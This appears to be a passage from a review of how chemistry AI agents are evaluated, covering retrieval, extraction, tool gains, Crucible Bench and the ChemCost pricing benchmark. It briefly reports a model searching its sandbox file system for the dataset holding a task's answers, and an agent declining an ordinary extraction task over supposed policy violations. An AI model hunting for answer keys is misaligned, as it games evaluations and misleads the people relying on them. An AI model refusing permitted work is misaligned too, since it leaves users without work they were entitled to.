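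The 37 per cent score shows that a correct answer in a retrieval test may not depend on retrieval. No search took place in the condition that scored 69 per cent, so poor searching can't explain the 31 per cent of answers that were wrong. Most of those were presumably failures to combine the facts, though some may be errors in the answer key or the grading.

The search loop beats giving the model the right passages from the start, and much of the difference comes from the loop making the model write down intermediate answers. When Astaraki and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step over the correct passages, its accuracy rose from 56.3 to 78.1 per cent, compared with 82.0 for the search loop. Two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern, with the loop ahead by about three points.

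For the runs with searches, Astaraki and colleagues also checked the logs for each fact in the chain. If no passage mentioned the fact, they recorded a gap in retrieval. If the passages contained the correct answer but the model gave a different one, they recorded a failure of composition. The final grading is less exact about substances, because the judging model accepts a molecular formula in place of the expected name, so C4H4O4 would count as correct for either maleic or fumaric acid.

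A test can also sort questions by whether the search found the evidence needed to answer them. *A Domain-Aware Pipeline for Structured Extraction and Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) does this with 100 questions about papers on superconductivity. A search succeeds only if the top ten results include a passage that a person marked as supporting the answer, so finding the right paper is not enough. The model's accuracy on the questions where the search succeeded measures its reading separately from the search.

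### Scoring a ranked list

Researchers can also test a search program on its own, without a model to answer questions. In *ChEmbed*, Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues (2025) trained an embedding model on 1.7 million pairs of queries and chemistry passages. One of their tests is to search 44,887 compound descriptions from PubChem for substances with a given role, such as blocking a particular enzyme. The answer key comes from roles that ChEBI's curators assigned, and the main results cover 518 roles with 4 to 30 compounds each.

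Nomic, the general-purpose model that ChEmbed is based on, had an average precision of 0.176 and found 20.4 per cent of the correct records in its first ten results. The best version of ChEmbed reached 0.315 and 33.4 per cent.

Average precision is high when the correct records come near the top of the list. To calculate it, one takes the precision at the rank of each correct record and averages the results:

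AP = (1/*R*) × (1/*r*₁ + 2/*r*₂ + … + *R*/*r*ᵣ)

where *R* is the number of correct records and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are their ranks. If four records are correct and appear at ranks 1, 3, 6 and 20, average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6 + 4/20) / 4 = 0.59. If they appear at ranks 7, 8, 9 and 10, it is only 0.28. Recall in the first ten results favours the list with the lower average precision, because it has all four correct records in the top ten and the other has three. A chemist who reads only the first few results would disagree.

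Recall at ten also can't reach 100 per cent for a role with more than ten compounds. If 40 compounds have a role, ten results can include at most 25 per cent of them. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues scored roles with more than 30 compounds separately, but a role with 30 still can't score above 33 per cent. ChEmbed's average of 33.4 per cent is therefore closer to the best possible score than it looks.

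Duplicate records also distort the count. The answer key for drugs that block factor Xa, a protein involved in blood clotting, has eight records but only six inhibitors, because three of the records are the forms of edoxaban described above. For one wording of the query, Nomic found three of the eight records in its first ten results and ChEmbed found seven. Nomic's three records could represent one to three inhibitors, while ChEmbed's seven must cover at least five of the six. Merging the edoxaban records would make sense for a list of drugs that block the protein, but not for a question about how much powder to weigh out.

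ChEmbed's improvement depends heavily on the wording of the descriptions. For 88 per cent of the correct pairs of compound and role, the description contained the role's exact name. When Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues removed the name, average precision fell to 0.091 for ChEmbed and 0.052 for Nomic. ChEmbed had also seen PubChem descriptions in training. The result therefore shows that ChEmbed is good at finding descriptions that state a role, but gives much less evidence about whether it could find a compound whose description doesn't.

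Answer keys can also be incomplete. In another of the team's tests, a language model wrote each query from a single paragraph, and only that paragraph counts as correct. An expert reviewed 50 cases and found another strongly relevant passage in 32 of them. The share may be different in the whole benchmark, because in half of the 50 the search had failed to put the expected paragraph in its top ten. But some of those failed searches had evidently returned reasonable results.

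### Extracting data from papers

A database record has labelled fields, whereas a paper may give a compound's name in the text, its structure in a drawing and its measurements in a table. In *Benchmarking Agentic Systems in Automated Scientific Information Extraction with ChemX*, Vepreva, Razlivina and colleagues (2025) present ten datasets that people compiled from such papers, and test extraction on two of them, using three articles for each. The two datasets cover nanozymes, which are nanoparticles that act like enzymes, and complexes in which a molecule binds a metal atom.

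| System | Nanozymes, precision | Nanozymes, recall | Complexes, precision | Complexes, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5, article converted to text first | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| ChatGPT Agent | – | – | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SLM-Matrix | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| nanoMINER | 0.90 | 0.74 | – | – |

ChatGPT Agent did not complete the nanozyme task because of supposed policy violations. The best system on that task, nanoMINER, was designed for the nanozyme dataset and can't handle the other dataset.

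These figures average over all the fields in a record, which is misleading for the complexes. Each record has five fields: a label from the article, a name, a SMILES string, a tag with two possible values, and a stability constant that measures how tightly the molecule holds the metal. Converting the articles to text raised GPT-5's average F1 from 0.23 to 0.35, but nearly all the gain came from the labels (0.35 to 0.80) and the tag (0.36 to 0.91). F1 for the stability constants, probably the data a chemist would most want, fell from 0.14 to zero, while ChatGPT Agent scored 0.70 on them.

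No system had an F1 above 0.05 for SMILES strings. Vepreva and colleagues explain that the systems had no tool for converting drawings of molecules into SMILES. The exact scores mean little because each dataset had only three articles, but it is unlikely to be due to chance that every system scored this low.

Extraction from drawings has since improved. In tests with 2026 models, Chen and colleagues gave ChemEAGLE 424 graphics containing 3,613 reactions, and scored finding a reaction separately from writing its structures exactly. General-purpose models working alone found up to 89 per cent of the reactions but wrote at most 31 per cent of those correctly. ChemEAGLE found 97 per cent and wrote 85 per cent of those correctly. Its language model mostly refers to molecules by number, and specialised programs write the structures.

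Salts and isomers account for many of the remaining errors. In 17 per cent of the reactions ChemEAGLE got wrong, the only error was in how the atoms were arranged in space, and in 11 per cent it was in a counter-ion, the charged partner in a salt. How much a wrong structure matters depends on what the data is for. Chen and colleagues found that adding misread structures to the training data made almost no difference to a program that ranked reaction conditions, but lowered the accuracy of a program that predicted products by 24 percentage points.

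### Frozen snapshots and live databases

ChemRAG-Bench and ChEmbed both search fixed collections. A fixed collection lets researchers repeat a test and give every model the same records. It also makes detailed scoring practical, since average precision requires knowing every correct record in advance, and a few new records could change the ranks. A live database may be offline or limit the number of requests, which would lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to chemistry. Tests that ask for reagent prices almost have to use a fixed collection because prices change often.

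Using a snapshot makes the test less like the real task. A search of 44,887 descriptions has far fewer similar records to confuse than a search of all of PubChem. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues also removed exact duplicates and kept one description per compound. A snapshot can't test whether a model detects that a record has changed, and a model may lose marks for giving a corrected value it learned elsewhere. The longer a snapshot is public, the more likely it is to be in the training data of new models. A live source allows questions about records added after a model was trained.

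Designers can combine the two by storing a query instead of an answer. They run the query on the live database at the same time as the model's test and compare the result with the model's answer. This works well for a count or a single value, provided the query is correct. Designers would still need to save what the database returned that day so that others can check the score later.

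## Comparing the same model with and without tools

A simple way to find out what tools contribute is to give a model the same questions twice, once with the tools and once without. The *tool gain* is the difference between the two scores:

tool gain = score with tools − score without tools

Some results in earlier sections are tool gains. In Runcie and colleagues' tests, o4-mini gained 14 points on ChemIQ when it could run code, and the models in ChemRAG-Bench gained about five points on average from retrieved passages. Rerunning a test with one part of the system removed, such as the tools, is called an *ablation*.

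A tool gain shows whether one model does better on one set of questions with one set of tools. A chemist needs to know this to decide whether to connect the tools, but the gain doesn't show why the model improved. With PubChem and a calculator, a model might do better on the caffeine question because it looks up a molar mass it didn't remember, stops making mistakes in division, or works in more steps when it calls tools. Extra steps can help even without tools, as step-by-step reasoning did for GPT-4o in the test by Astaraki and colleagues.

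The gain also depends on how good the model was already, since a model that scores 90 per cent alone can gain at most 10 points. One correction is to divide the gain by the room for improvement:

share recovered = (score with tools − score without) / (100 − score without)

Neither figure shows how many right answers became wrong when the model used tools. If tools fix 20 answers out of 100 and spoil 15, the net gain is 5 points, the same as if they had fixed 5 and spoiled none.

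### ChemToolAgent

Early chemistry agents were tested on only a few tasks; ChemCrow, for example, was tested on 14. *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) made a much broader comparison. Its agent connects GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 29 tools, including Python, web search, a PubChem search, RDKit functions and neural networks that predict properties and reactions. The paper tested the agent on 14 specialised tasks, with 50 questions each, and on 386 exam questions from MMLU, SciBench and GPQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the specialised tasks and the three exams.

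| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude alone | Claude with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic name from SMILES | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| Side effects | 44 | 70 | 62 | 68 |
| Product of a reaction | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| Reactants for a product | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| MMLU | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| SciBench | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| GPQA | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

The gains on the specialised tasks reflect the tools more than the models. Without a language model, the best specialised programs scored 78 per cent on products and 42 per cent on reactants, almost exactly the same as the agent. GPT-4o gained more than Claude on products (66 points against 58), but only because it started lower. Both closed about three quarters of the gap between their score without tools and 100 per cent.

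Gains from tools are meaningful only if the tools weren't trained on the test answers. Yu and colleagues trained their own property predictors without the test questions. They could not check the training data of IBM's reaction predictor, but a version retrained without the test questions did about as well, so any leak was probably small.

On the exam questions, tools lowered the score in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Claude on SciBench, which consists of calculations. Yu and colleagues attribute this to Claude's frequent use of Python.

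The losses on MMLU are less dramatic than they look. GPT-4o's loss of 9.5 points amounts to about 7 questions out of 70, and the team had left out questions that every model got right in preliminary tests, which magnifies any difference. When the prompt included five worked examples, Claude did better with tools (82.9 per cent) than without them (78.6), reversing its loss, but GPT-4o still did slightly worse with tools.

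A chemist and two doctoral students then classified the errors of the GPT-4o version. On the specialised tasks, tools caused over 99 per cent of the 102 errors, mostly because the neural networks made wrong predictions. On MMLU, over 90 per cent of the 64 errors were in the model's reasoning.

One MMLU question asks what remains after 1.0 g of rubidium reacts with 1.0 g of bromine. The agent used Python to convert the masses correctly to 0.0117 mol of rubidium and 0.0063 mol of bromine. It then calculated that the rubidium needed only 0.00585 mol of bromine, less than was available. But it still concluded that the bromine would run out first, a mistake that a calculator can't prevent.

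Yu and colleagues suggest that agents make more such mistakes because they must switch between planning, choosing tools and reading results, and because tool outputs can confuse them. That is plausible, but the error count covers only the version with tools, so it doesn't show how many of the same mistakes GPT-4o would have made without them.

### The cost of calling a tool

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tested the idea directly, though not in chemistry. They gave small or older models arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant text, and changed one part of the tool-calling process at a time. GPT-4.1-mini got 90.7 per cent right without tools and 86.8 per cent when the prompt used the tool-calling format but offered no tool. Accuracy fell to 48.8 per cent with a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful, and rose to 76.6 per cent with a working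 one, 14 points below the score without tools.

Zhang and colleagues count the 38-point drop with the dummy calculator as the overhead of calling tools, and the 28-point recovery as the benefit of real calculation. Both figures are probably too large, because a calculator that returns nothing can do more harm than having no calculator. The total loss of 14 points doesn't have this problem. The irrelevant text doesn't explain that loss either, since the loss was 18 points on the original problems.

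In another condition, the calculator returned the correct final answer. GPT-4.1-mini scored only 82.2 per cent, so it must sometimes have failed to report an answer it had been given.

The model had little to gain from a calculator. Without tools, it could solve 95 per cent of the questions it got right with the working calculator but not with the dummy. On questions that required finding facts in a text, where it also had search tools, the loss was only 0.6 points. MMLU is closer to the arithmetic problems in this respect than to naming molecules from SMILES strings, because GPT-4o already knew most of the MMLU answers but could hardly name a molecule without help.

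### Crucible Bench

The gains from tools are large with newer models and harder tasks. In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 14 open-weight models in November on Crucible Bench, which has 1,078 tasks from 18 published datasets. The tasks cover designing molecules, planning how to make them, simulating their behaviour and identifying them from measurements. The models can call 75 specialised tools, plus general ones for running Python, handling files and looking up chemical names.

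The models' code runs in an offline sandbox, with the reference answers stored outside it. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to predict the yield of a reaction. It guessed which published dataset the question came from and searched the file system for a copy, but found nothing. If it had been able to download the dataset, part of the improvement with tools would have come from looking up the answer.

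Fixed programs, rather than a language model, grade the answers. For example, a calculated reaction barrier must be within 2 kcal/mol of the reference value, and suggested catalysts and solvents must match the recorded ones after conversion to canonical SMILES. This makes the grading repeatable, but a workable synthesis route scores zero if it differs from the one in the patent.

Liu and colleagues then reran every task with all tool calls disabled. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the table shows seven of the models.

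| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Rank without | Rank with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.239 | 0.545 | 0.306 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.212 | 0.540 | 0.328 | 5 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.242 | 0.531 | 0.289 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.129 | 0.404 | 0.275 | 14 | 9 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.194 | 0.389 | 0.195 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.153 | 0.306 | 0.153 | 12 | 13 |
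| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.148 | 0.302 | 0.154 | 13 | 14 |

Every model at least doubled its score with tools. The rankings with and without tools are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.83, but Gemma-4-26B-A4B rose from last without tools to ninth with them, while GPT-oss-120b fell from eighth to eleventh. A chemist who chose between these two by their scores without tools would pick the one that does worse with tools.

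Liu and colleagues observe that models that score higher with tools also gain more from them. The correlation is 0.94 across the 14 models, but much of that is because the gain is calculated from the score with tools. A model's score *without* tools predicts its gain only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.57.

Crucible's tools widened the range of the models' scores from 0.11 to 0.24, whereas ChemToolAgent's tools brought GPT-4o and Claude to nearly the same scores. This is probably because a tool that predicts the product of a reaction does the whole task, while many of Crucible's tools are programs that the model must know how to set up.

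Su and colleagues' results with the smell-prediction program NOSE support this explanation. The weak Qwen3.5-9B gained more from the program on questions about how an edited molecule would smell (F1 rose from 0.035 to 0.248) than DeepSeek V4 Pro did (0.160 to 0.312). The program didn't help with questions it wasn't designed for. Its output lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the smell of mixtures from 0.190 to 0.149.

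Part of Crucible's gain is there by design. In 50 tasks, the model looks for the best reaction conditions by running simulated experiments, which return published yields, and an answer it hasn't tested scores zero. Without tools it can't test anything. Another 20 tasks require output files, which a model presumably can't produce without tools either. These 70 tasks account for about 0.026 of GLM-5.3's gain of 0.306. In other benchmarks, a very low score without tools is a useful check that models can't answer from memory, as in the tool-free runs of *Can Agents Price a Reaction?*

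The rest of the gain is hard to divide among the tools, because Liu and colleagues removed the databases, the simulation programs, Python and the name lookup all at once, and they report the scores without tools only as overall averages. The tools probably contributed little to predicting yields, where the best score with tools was 0.26, the same as a model would get by answering "83 per cent" every time.

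### When the tools run and the chemistry is wrong

Liu and colleagues also classified all 9,587 tool-assisted answers that received less than full credit. In design tasks, the most common failure was a molecule that didn't bind to its target protein as required. In planning, it was a set of reaction conditions that didn't match the recorded one, and in analysis, it was an isomer with the right formula but the wrong structure. In simulation, 78 per cent of the failures were values outside the tolerance, and for most models, more than half of these missed by less than twice the tolerance.

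Many of these answers came from tools that had worked properly. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to calculate the energy barrier for a hydroxide ion replacing the fluorine in fluoromethane. It chose an accurate method but a poor basis set (the mathematical functions that describe where the electrons can be). The set lacked the diffuse functions needed for the loosely held electrons of a negative ion. All three calculations finished normally and gave a barrier of −12.7 kcal/mol, compared with a reference value of −2.7 kcal/mol. The software had listed a suitable basis set, but the model identified the problem only after using up its computing time.

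Other errors began when a model failed to match a compound's name to its structure. MiMo-V2.6-Flash had to suggest conditions for a reaction whose recorded catalyst was DMAP, or 4-(dimethylamino)pyridine. The SMILES string for DMAP is `CN(C)c1ccncc1`, but the model wrote `CN(C)c1cccnc1`, which has the ring nitrogen one place off. The model ran its string through RDKit, which accepted it. One of its ten suggestions named DMAP in the correct solvent and would have earned full credit with the right string. The model could have looked up the name but didn't.

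The models also ignored warnings. Seven design tasks have no solution, and the correct response is to say so. The 14 models instead submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that a condition could not be met.

Expectations from training could also outweigh evidence. For reactions with yields below 20 per cent, only one of 140 predictions came within 10 percentage points of the actual yield. In the optimisation tasks on Suzuki coupling, the three best models overall started with XPhos and SPhos, two well-known ligands (molecules that attach to the palladium catalyst). They rarely tried triphenylphosphine, which had the highest average yield in most of the tasks. Ling-3.0-Flash, which ranked twelfth overall, scored best on optimisation.

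Some failures were unrelated to chemistry. For example, GLM-5.3 found ten synthesis routes for one molecule, and all ten passed the official validity check. But the model misplaced a bracket when it retyped the file to submit it, and it scored zero.

### Giving the model more information in steps

Comparing a model with all its tools to the same model with none gives only two data points. Researchers can learn more by increasing the information in steps, which is called graded access. Lee and Rondinelli (2026) did this in *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?* with an agent based on Claude Opus 5. The agent had to calculate the energy needed to move a molecule's electrons into a higher state, for 558 known cases in 84 molecules. The hardest decision is which electrons and orbitals to treat in full detail, because leaving out an important one gives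 the wrong answer and including too many makes the calculation impossibly long.

The agent could run the same quantum chemistry program at every level. "Found" is the share of the 558 cases for which the agent produced a value that Lee and Rondinelli could confidently match to the reference. The mean error covers only those cases.

| Level | Information supplied | Found | Mean error (eV) | Calculations run |
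|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Manuals and a database of published calculations | 24.9% | 0.373 | 131 |
| Decision | The same, plus rules for diagnosing and fixing failed calculations | 44.1% | 0.339 | 576 |
| Replication | All the settings and data behind the reference values | 67.7% | 0.023 | 2,459 |

Moving from baseline to decision adds advice on procedure rather than data or software, and it nearly doubled the share of cases found. The number of calculations also more than quadrupled, so some of the improvement may have come from extra attempts. The detailed results suggest that the content of the rules mattered too. One rule explains how to find Rydberg states, in which an electron moves far from the molecule, and the share of these found rose from 4.8 to 46.0 per cent, while the share for transition-metal compounds rose only from 18.8 to 20.8 per cent.

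The rules didn't make individual results more accurate. On the 109 cases found at both levels, the mean error was 0.242 eV at the baseline and 0.268 eV with the rules. The lower overall error at the decision level must therefore come from the cases found at only one level.

At the replication level, the agent no longer had to choose the settings, but it still missed 180 cases. In 117 of them it used all eight of its allowed attempts, and more information about chemistry would probably not have helped.

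Lee and Rondinelli told the agent to ignore anything it already knew about the reference collection, so that it wouldn't rely on memory at the lower levels. An instruction can't guarantee that, so the baseline may include some remembered settings.

Researchers can also start with a full set of tools and remove them in groups. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (2026) compares runs of Claude Opus 5.5 with all the tools, with the 16 left after removing all 26 on one server, and with web search alone. That server held a graph of chemical reactions, written procedures, rules of thumb and a table of facts about compounds, so removing it takes away both data and advice. To test the effect of each separately, designers need to group tools by what they do rather than by where they run.

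### A comparison with five conditions

For questions that combine a lookup with a calculation, testing five conditions would show much more than testing two: no tools, a calculator only, a database only, both tools, and a calculator with the correct data supplied in the prompt. The calculator needs its own condition because it may help a good deal even without a database, as Wang and colleagues' ChemAbacus results on heavy arithmetic suggest.

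Suppose a model gets the right data 40 per cent of the time from memory and 80 per cent with a database. Its arithmetic is right 50 per cent of the time without a calculator and 90 per cent with one. The table shows its expected percentage scores on two sets of questions. In the chained set, every question needs a lookup followed by a calculation, and errors in the two steps are independent. In the separate set, half of the questions ask only for a fact, and half supply the data and ask only for a calculation.

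| Condition | Chained questions | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 20 | 45 |
| Calculator only | 36 | 65 |
| Database only | 40 | 65 |
| Both | 72 | 85 |
| Calculator, with correct data supplied | 90 | 95 |

On the separate questions, each tool adds 20 points and the two together add 40. On the chained questions, the calculator alone adds 16 points and the database alone adds 20, but together they add 52. The extra 16 points are an *interaction*, which is the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate ones:

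interaction = both − calculator only − database only + no tools

The interaction is 72 − 36 − 40 + 20 = 16 for the chained questions and 85 − 65 − 65 + 45 = 0 for the separate ones. It arises in the chained questions because a correct answer requires both the right molar mass and a correct division.

When tools interact, the measured benefit of each one depends on which others the model already has. Adding the calculator to the model alone raises its score on the chained questions by 16 points, but removing it from the full set lowers the score by 32. Testing tools only one at a time therefore understates their combined benefit, while adding up the losses from removing each one overstates it, giving 68 points when the full set gains only 52.

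The last row shows how much the model loses in getting the data. On the chained questions, supplying the correct data raises the score from 72 to 90, so 18 of the 28 missing points come from failed lookups and the other 10 from faulty calculation. (On the fact questions in the separate set, supplying the data gives away the answer.)

The same figures can reveal a cost of handling several tools at once. If errors are independent, the expected score with both tools on chained questions is

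calculator only × database only / no tools

which is 36 × 40 / 20 = 72. A real model that scored 60 might be losing track of the question while switching between tools, as Yu and colleagues suspected of ChemToolAgent. The estimate is unreliable when the score without tools is close to zero, because a small error in that score then changes the result enormously.

For a fair comparison, the run without tools should also let the model work in steps and write down intermediate values. Otherwise some of the gain will come from the extra steps rather than the tools.

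The five conditions don't separate recognition from retrieval, because a model given the molar mass doesn't need to do either. A sixth condition could give the model the number of the correct database entry and let it look up the rest. If a model does better with "caffeine, PubChem compound 2519" in the prompt than with only "caffeine", it had probably been looking up the wrong substance.

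## A benchmark that chains price lookups into a calculation

ChemCost tests real agents on chained questions of this kind. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* introduced the benchmark in May 2026, and its task is to work out what a reaction's ingredients cost per gram of product. For each reaction, the agent has to find every ingredient in a price database, choose a pack to buy, add up the prices and divide by the mass of product. The answer is a single number, so a program can grade it against the correct cost without a human or language model.

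### The reactions and the prices

About 90% of ChemCost's 1,427 reactions come from two sources, the Open Reaction Database (701) and textbooks of named reactions (588). The rest are 68 records from PaRoutes, a library for testing synthesis-planning programs, 17 from a collection of procedures for a chemistry robot, 11 from *Organic Syntheses*, and 42 that the designers wrote to cover awkward cases.

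The designers started with 2,205 records. They dropped 258 because the product had no valid molecular weight, 53 because an ingredient didn't match a definite structure, 389 because at least one ingredient had no price, and 78 in a final check. This filtering removed the hardest names and the rarest chemicals, which makes ChemCost easier than pricing whatever reaction a chemist needs.

The prices come from a fixed snapshot of 230,775 quotes for 2,261 chemicals, from Sigma-Aldrich and marketplaces such as MolPort. Each quote gives the supplier, pack size, price and purity, which is at least 95 per cent.

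The agent sees each ingredient's name, role, molecular weight and number of equivalents, which is its amount in moles relative to the limiting reagent (the ingredient that runs out first). It also gets the product's molecular weight and the yield, which is the percentage of the theoretical amount of product that the reaction produces. The designers withhold prices, SMILES strings and CAS numbers.

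The agent has four tools:

- a name search that returns candidate substances and their molecular weights
- a quote lookup that accepts a name or a SMILES string
- an RDKit function that calculates a molecular weight from a SMILES string
- a calculator

The instructions give the full purchasing rule and cost formula, so the agent doesn't need to know how chemists budget. A reaction with three ingredients takes about seven calls (three name searches, three quote lookups and a calculation), and the limit is 40 rounds.

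### From packs to a cost per gram

Every calculation assumes a reaction with 1 mmol (a thousandth of a mole) of the limiting reagent. The agent first works out how much of each ingredient the reaction needs:

mass needed (g) = equivalents × molecular weight × 0.001

It must then buy the smallest pack that holds at least that much. If no pack is big enough, it buys as many of the largest packs as it needs. Solvents don't count. The cost is

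cost per gram = total price of the packs / (product molecular weight × 0.001 × yield / 100)

In an invented example, a reaction has three ingredients besides the solvent and a yield of 80 per cent. One ingredient is triethylamine, a common base, listed as TEA. The reaction uses 5 mol% of the catalyst, or 0.05 equivalents, and suppliers sell the catalyst only in 0.25 g packs.

| Ingredient | Equivalents | Molecular weight | Mass needed | Pack | Price |
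|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | 1.0 | 150 | 0.150 g | 1 g | $30 |
| Triethylamine | 2.0 | 101.2 | 0.202 g | 25 g | $12 |
| Catalyst | 0.05 | 200 | 0.010 g | 0.25 g | $45 |

The three packs cost $87. The product has a molecular weight of 200, so the reaction makes 200 × 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.16 g, and the cost is 87 / 0.16 = $543.75 per gram.

A chemist would actually pay $87 to make a gram, because a whole gram needs 6.25 times as much of everything and the same three packs hold enough. The designers acknowledge that the label is the cost of a 1 mmol reaction divided by the product it yields, not the cost of making one gram. An agent that charged only for the material used would get about $40 per gram, which is even further from the label. ChemCost therefore tests whether an agent can follow a stated procedure, and a sensible estimate by another method scores zero.

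The rule can also force an agent to buy a more expensive pack. If one supplier sells 100 mg for $40 and another sells 1 g for $15, an agent that needs 50 mg must buy the 100 mg pack. And the instructions don't specify which price to use when several suppliers sell the same smallest size. With about 100 quotes per chemical on average, that probably happens often, so an agent that follows the rules may still lose the mark because it used a different supplier's price from the one in the answer key.

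### Which mistakes change the cost

ChemCost counts an answer as correct if it is within a set percentage of the true cost, usually 10 or 25 per cent. For a predicted cost *ĉ* and a true cost *c*, the 10 per cent test is

|ĉ − c| / c ≤ 0.10

Such a test catches errors like the one in the second row of the invented reaction, where the agent took TEA to mean triethanolamine, priced at $20 a pack.

| Mistake | Packs | Cost per gram | Error | Within 10% | Within 25% |
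|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $87 | $543.75 | 0 | yes | yes |
| TEA taken as triethanolamine | $95 | $593.75 | +9.2% | yes | yes |
| 1 equivalent of triethylamine instead of 2 | $87 | $543.75 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Catalyst taken as 50 mol% instead of 5 | $87 | $543.75 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Triethylamine left out | $75 | $468.75 | −13.8% | no | yes |
| Yield ignored | $87 | $435.00 | −20.0% | no | yes |
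| Catalyst taken as 5 equivalents instead of 5 mol% | $222 | $1,387.50 | +155.2% | no | no |

A total calculated with the wrong base passes even the stricter test, because the $8 difference is a small part of an $87 bill. If the other two packs had cost $10 together instead of $75, the same mistake would have caused a 36 per cent error and failed both tests. So whether a failure of recognition lowers ChemCost's score depends on the cost of the other chemicals in the reaction. Errors in two prices can also cancel out and give exactly the right total.

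Most mistakes about quantity have no effect because one pack is still enough. At 1 mmol scale, a reaction needs a fraction of a gram of most ingredients, while the smallest pack may hold a gram or more. The 25 g pack of triethylamine would be enough for over 200 equivalents, so halving or doubling the quantity makes no difference. Even a tenfold mistake about the catalyst would bring the quantity to only 0.1 g, which one pack covers.

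A quantity error affects the cost only when it changes which packs the agent buys, or how many. For example, an agent that reads 5 mol% as 5 equivalents calculates that it needs 1 g of catalyst and buys four packs for $180. Any error in the yield or the product's molecular weight changes the answer, because the formula divides by both, but the ordinary version of the test gives the agent these values.

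### Accuracy with and without tools

The table gives the percentage of costs that each agent got within 10 and 25 per cent of the right answer. Missing answers counted as wrong.

| Agent | Within 10% | Within 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Human chemists | 57.0 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 34.6 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.0 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5 | 24.7 | 38.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.7 | 37.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.3 | 34.6 |
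| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.7 | 6.2 |

Three chemistry-trained models did worse still. LlaSMol-7B came within 25 per cent of the true cost 1.2 per cent of the time, and ChemDFM-v2.0-14B and ChemLLM-20B never did. They made almost no tool calls, so they had no prices to calculate with.

The designers also ran three of the models without tools. They tried asking for the cost directly, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and showing two worked examples first. The first column of figures gives each model's best result from these attempts.

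| Model | No tools, within 25% | Tools, within 1% | Tools, within 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 7.4 | 16.0 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.1 | 14.8 | 49.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1 | 11.1 | 34.6 |

A model without tools has to guess what each pack cost on the day of the snapshot, so low scores are no surprise. The scores don't show whether the models could do the arithmetic. Testing that would require a run with the correct pack prices in the prompt. Qwen3.5-Plus did best with the worked examples, perhaps because they showed roughly what a small pack costs.

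The column for answers within 1 per cent is the most informative, because the procedure is fixed and an agent that buys the right packs at the right prices gets the exact cost apart from rounding. Qwen3.5-Plus did this for 16.0 per cent of the reactions. The other 34.6 points of its 50.6 per cent headline score come from answers that are within 25 per cent of the correct cost but contain some discrepancy, such as a wrong substance, a wrong pack or another supplier's price. Those answers may be good enough for a rough budget, but 16.0 per cent is a better estimate of how often the agent completes the whole chain correctly.

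Newer models may do much better. ChemCost's published results don't include Claude Opus 5, which did very well on ChemAbacus. They also don't include Claude Fable 5, released in June (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

### The human reference

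Three chemists with graduate degrees and laboratory experience priced the same reactions under the same rules. They could search the same price database and look up names in public references, but could not use a language model. They had no time limit per reaction and spent about 30 hours in total.

The chemists got 66.9 per cent of the costs within 25 per cent of the answer key, which is well ahead of the agents but low for trained people following written instructions. Some of the misses must be the chemists' mistakes, but others may come from errors in the key, which depends on the designers' software having matched every name to the right substance, and on which price it took when several suppliers sold the same pack. Only one chemist priced each reaction, so the results can't distinguish the two. If two chemists had independently reached the same "wrong" cost, the error would more likely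 be in the key.

Until someone checks this, 100 per cent may not be an attainable score for an agent either.

### Noisy descriptions

Real laboratory procedures are messier than ChemCost's tidy lists, so the designers made five noisy versions of the input:

- *Names* replaces some names with abbreviations, formulas or synonyms, such as TEA.
- *Quantities* rewrites amounts as mol%, volumes or phrases such as "a few drops".
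- *Missing fields* removes information such as molecular weights, yields and roles.
- *Format* turns the list into prose or adds the errors of a bad scan. The last letter of CH3I (iodomethane), for example, becomes a lower-case L.
- *All four* combines them.

The correct costs stay the same. These are the percentages within 10 per cent of the true cost:

| Agent | Clean | Names | Quantities | Missing fields | Format | All four |
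|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human chemists | 57.0 | 55.3 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.0 | 38.3 | 37.0 | 34.6 | 22.2 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 34.6 | 30.9 | 34.6 | 32.1 | 18.5 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | 24.7 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 22.2 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.7 | 21.0 | 29.6 | 25.9 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
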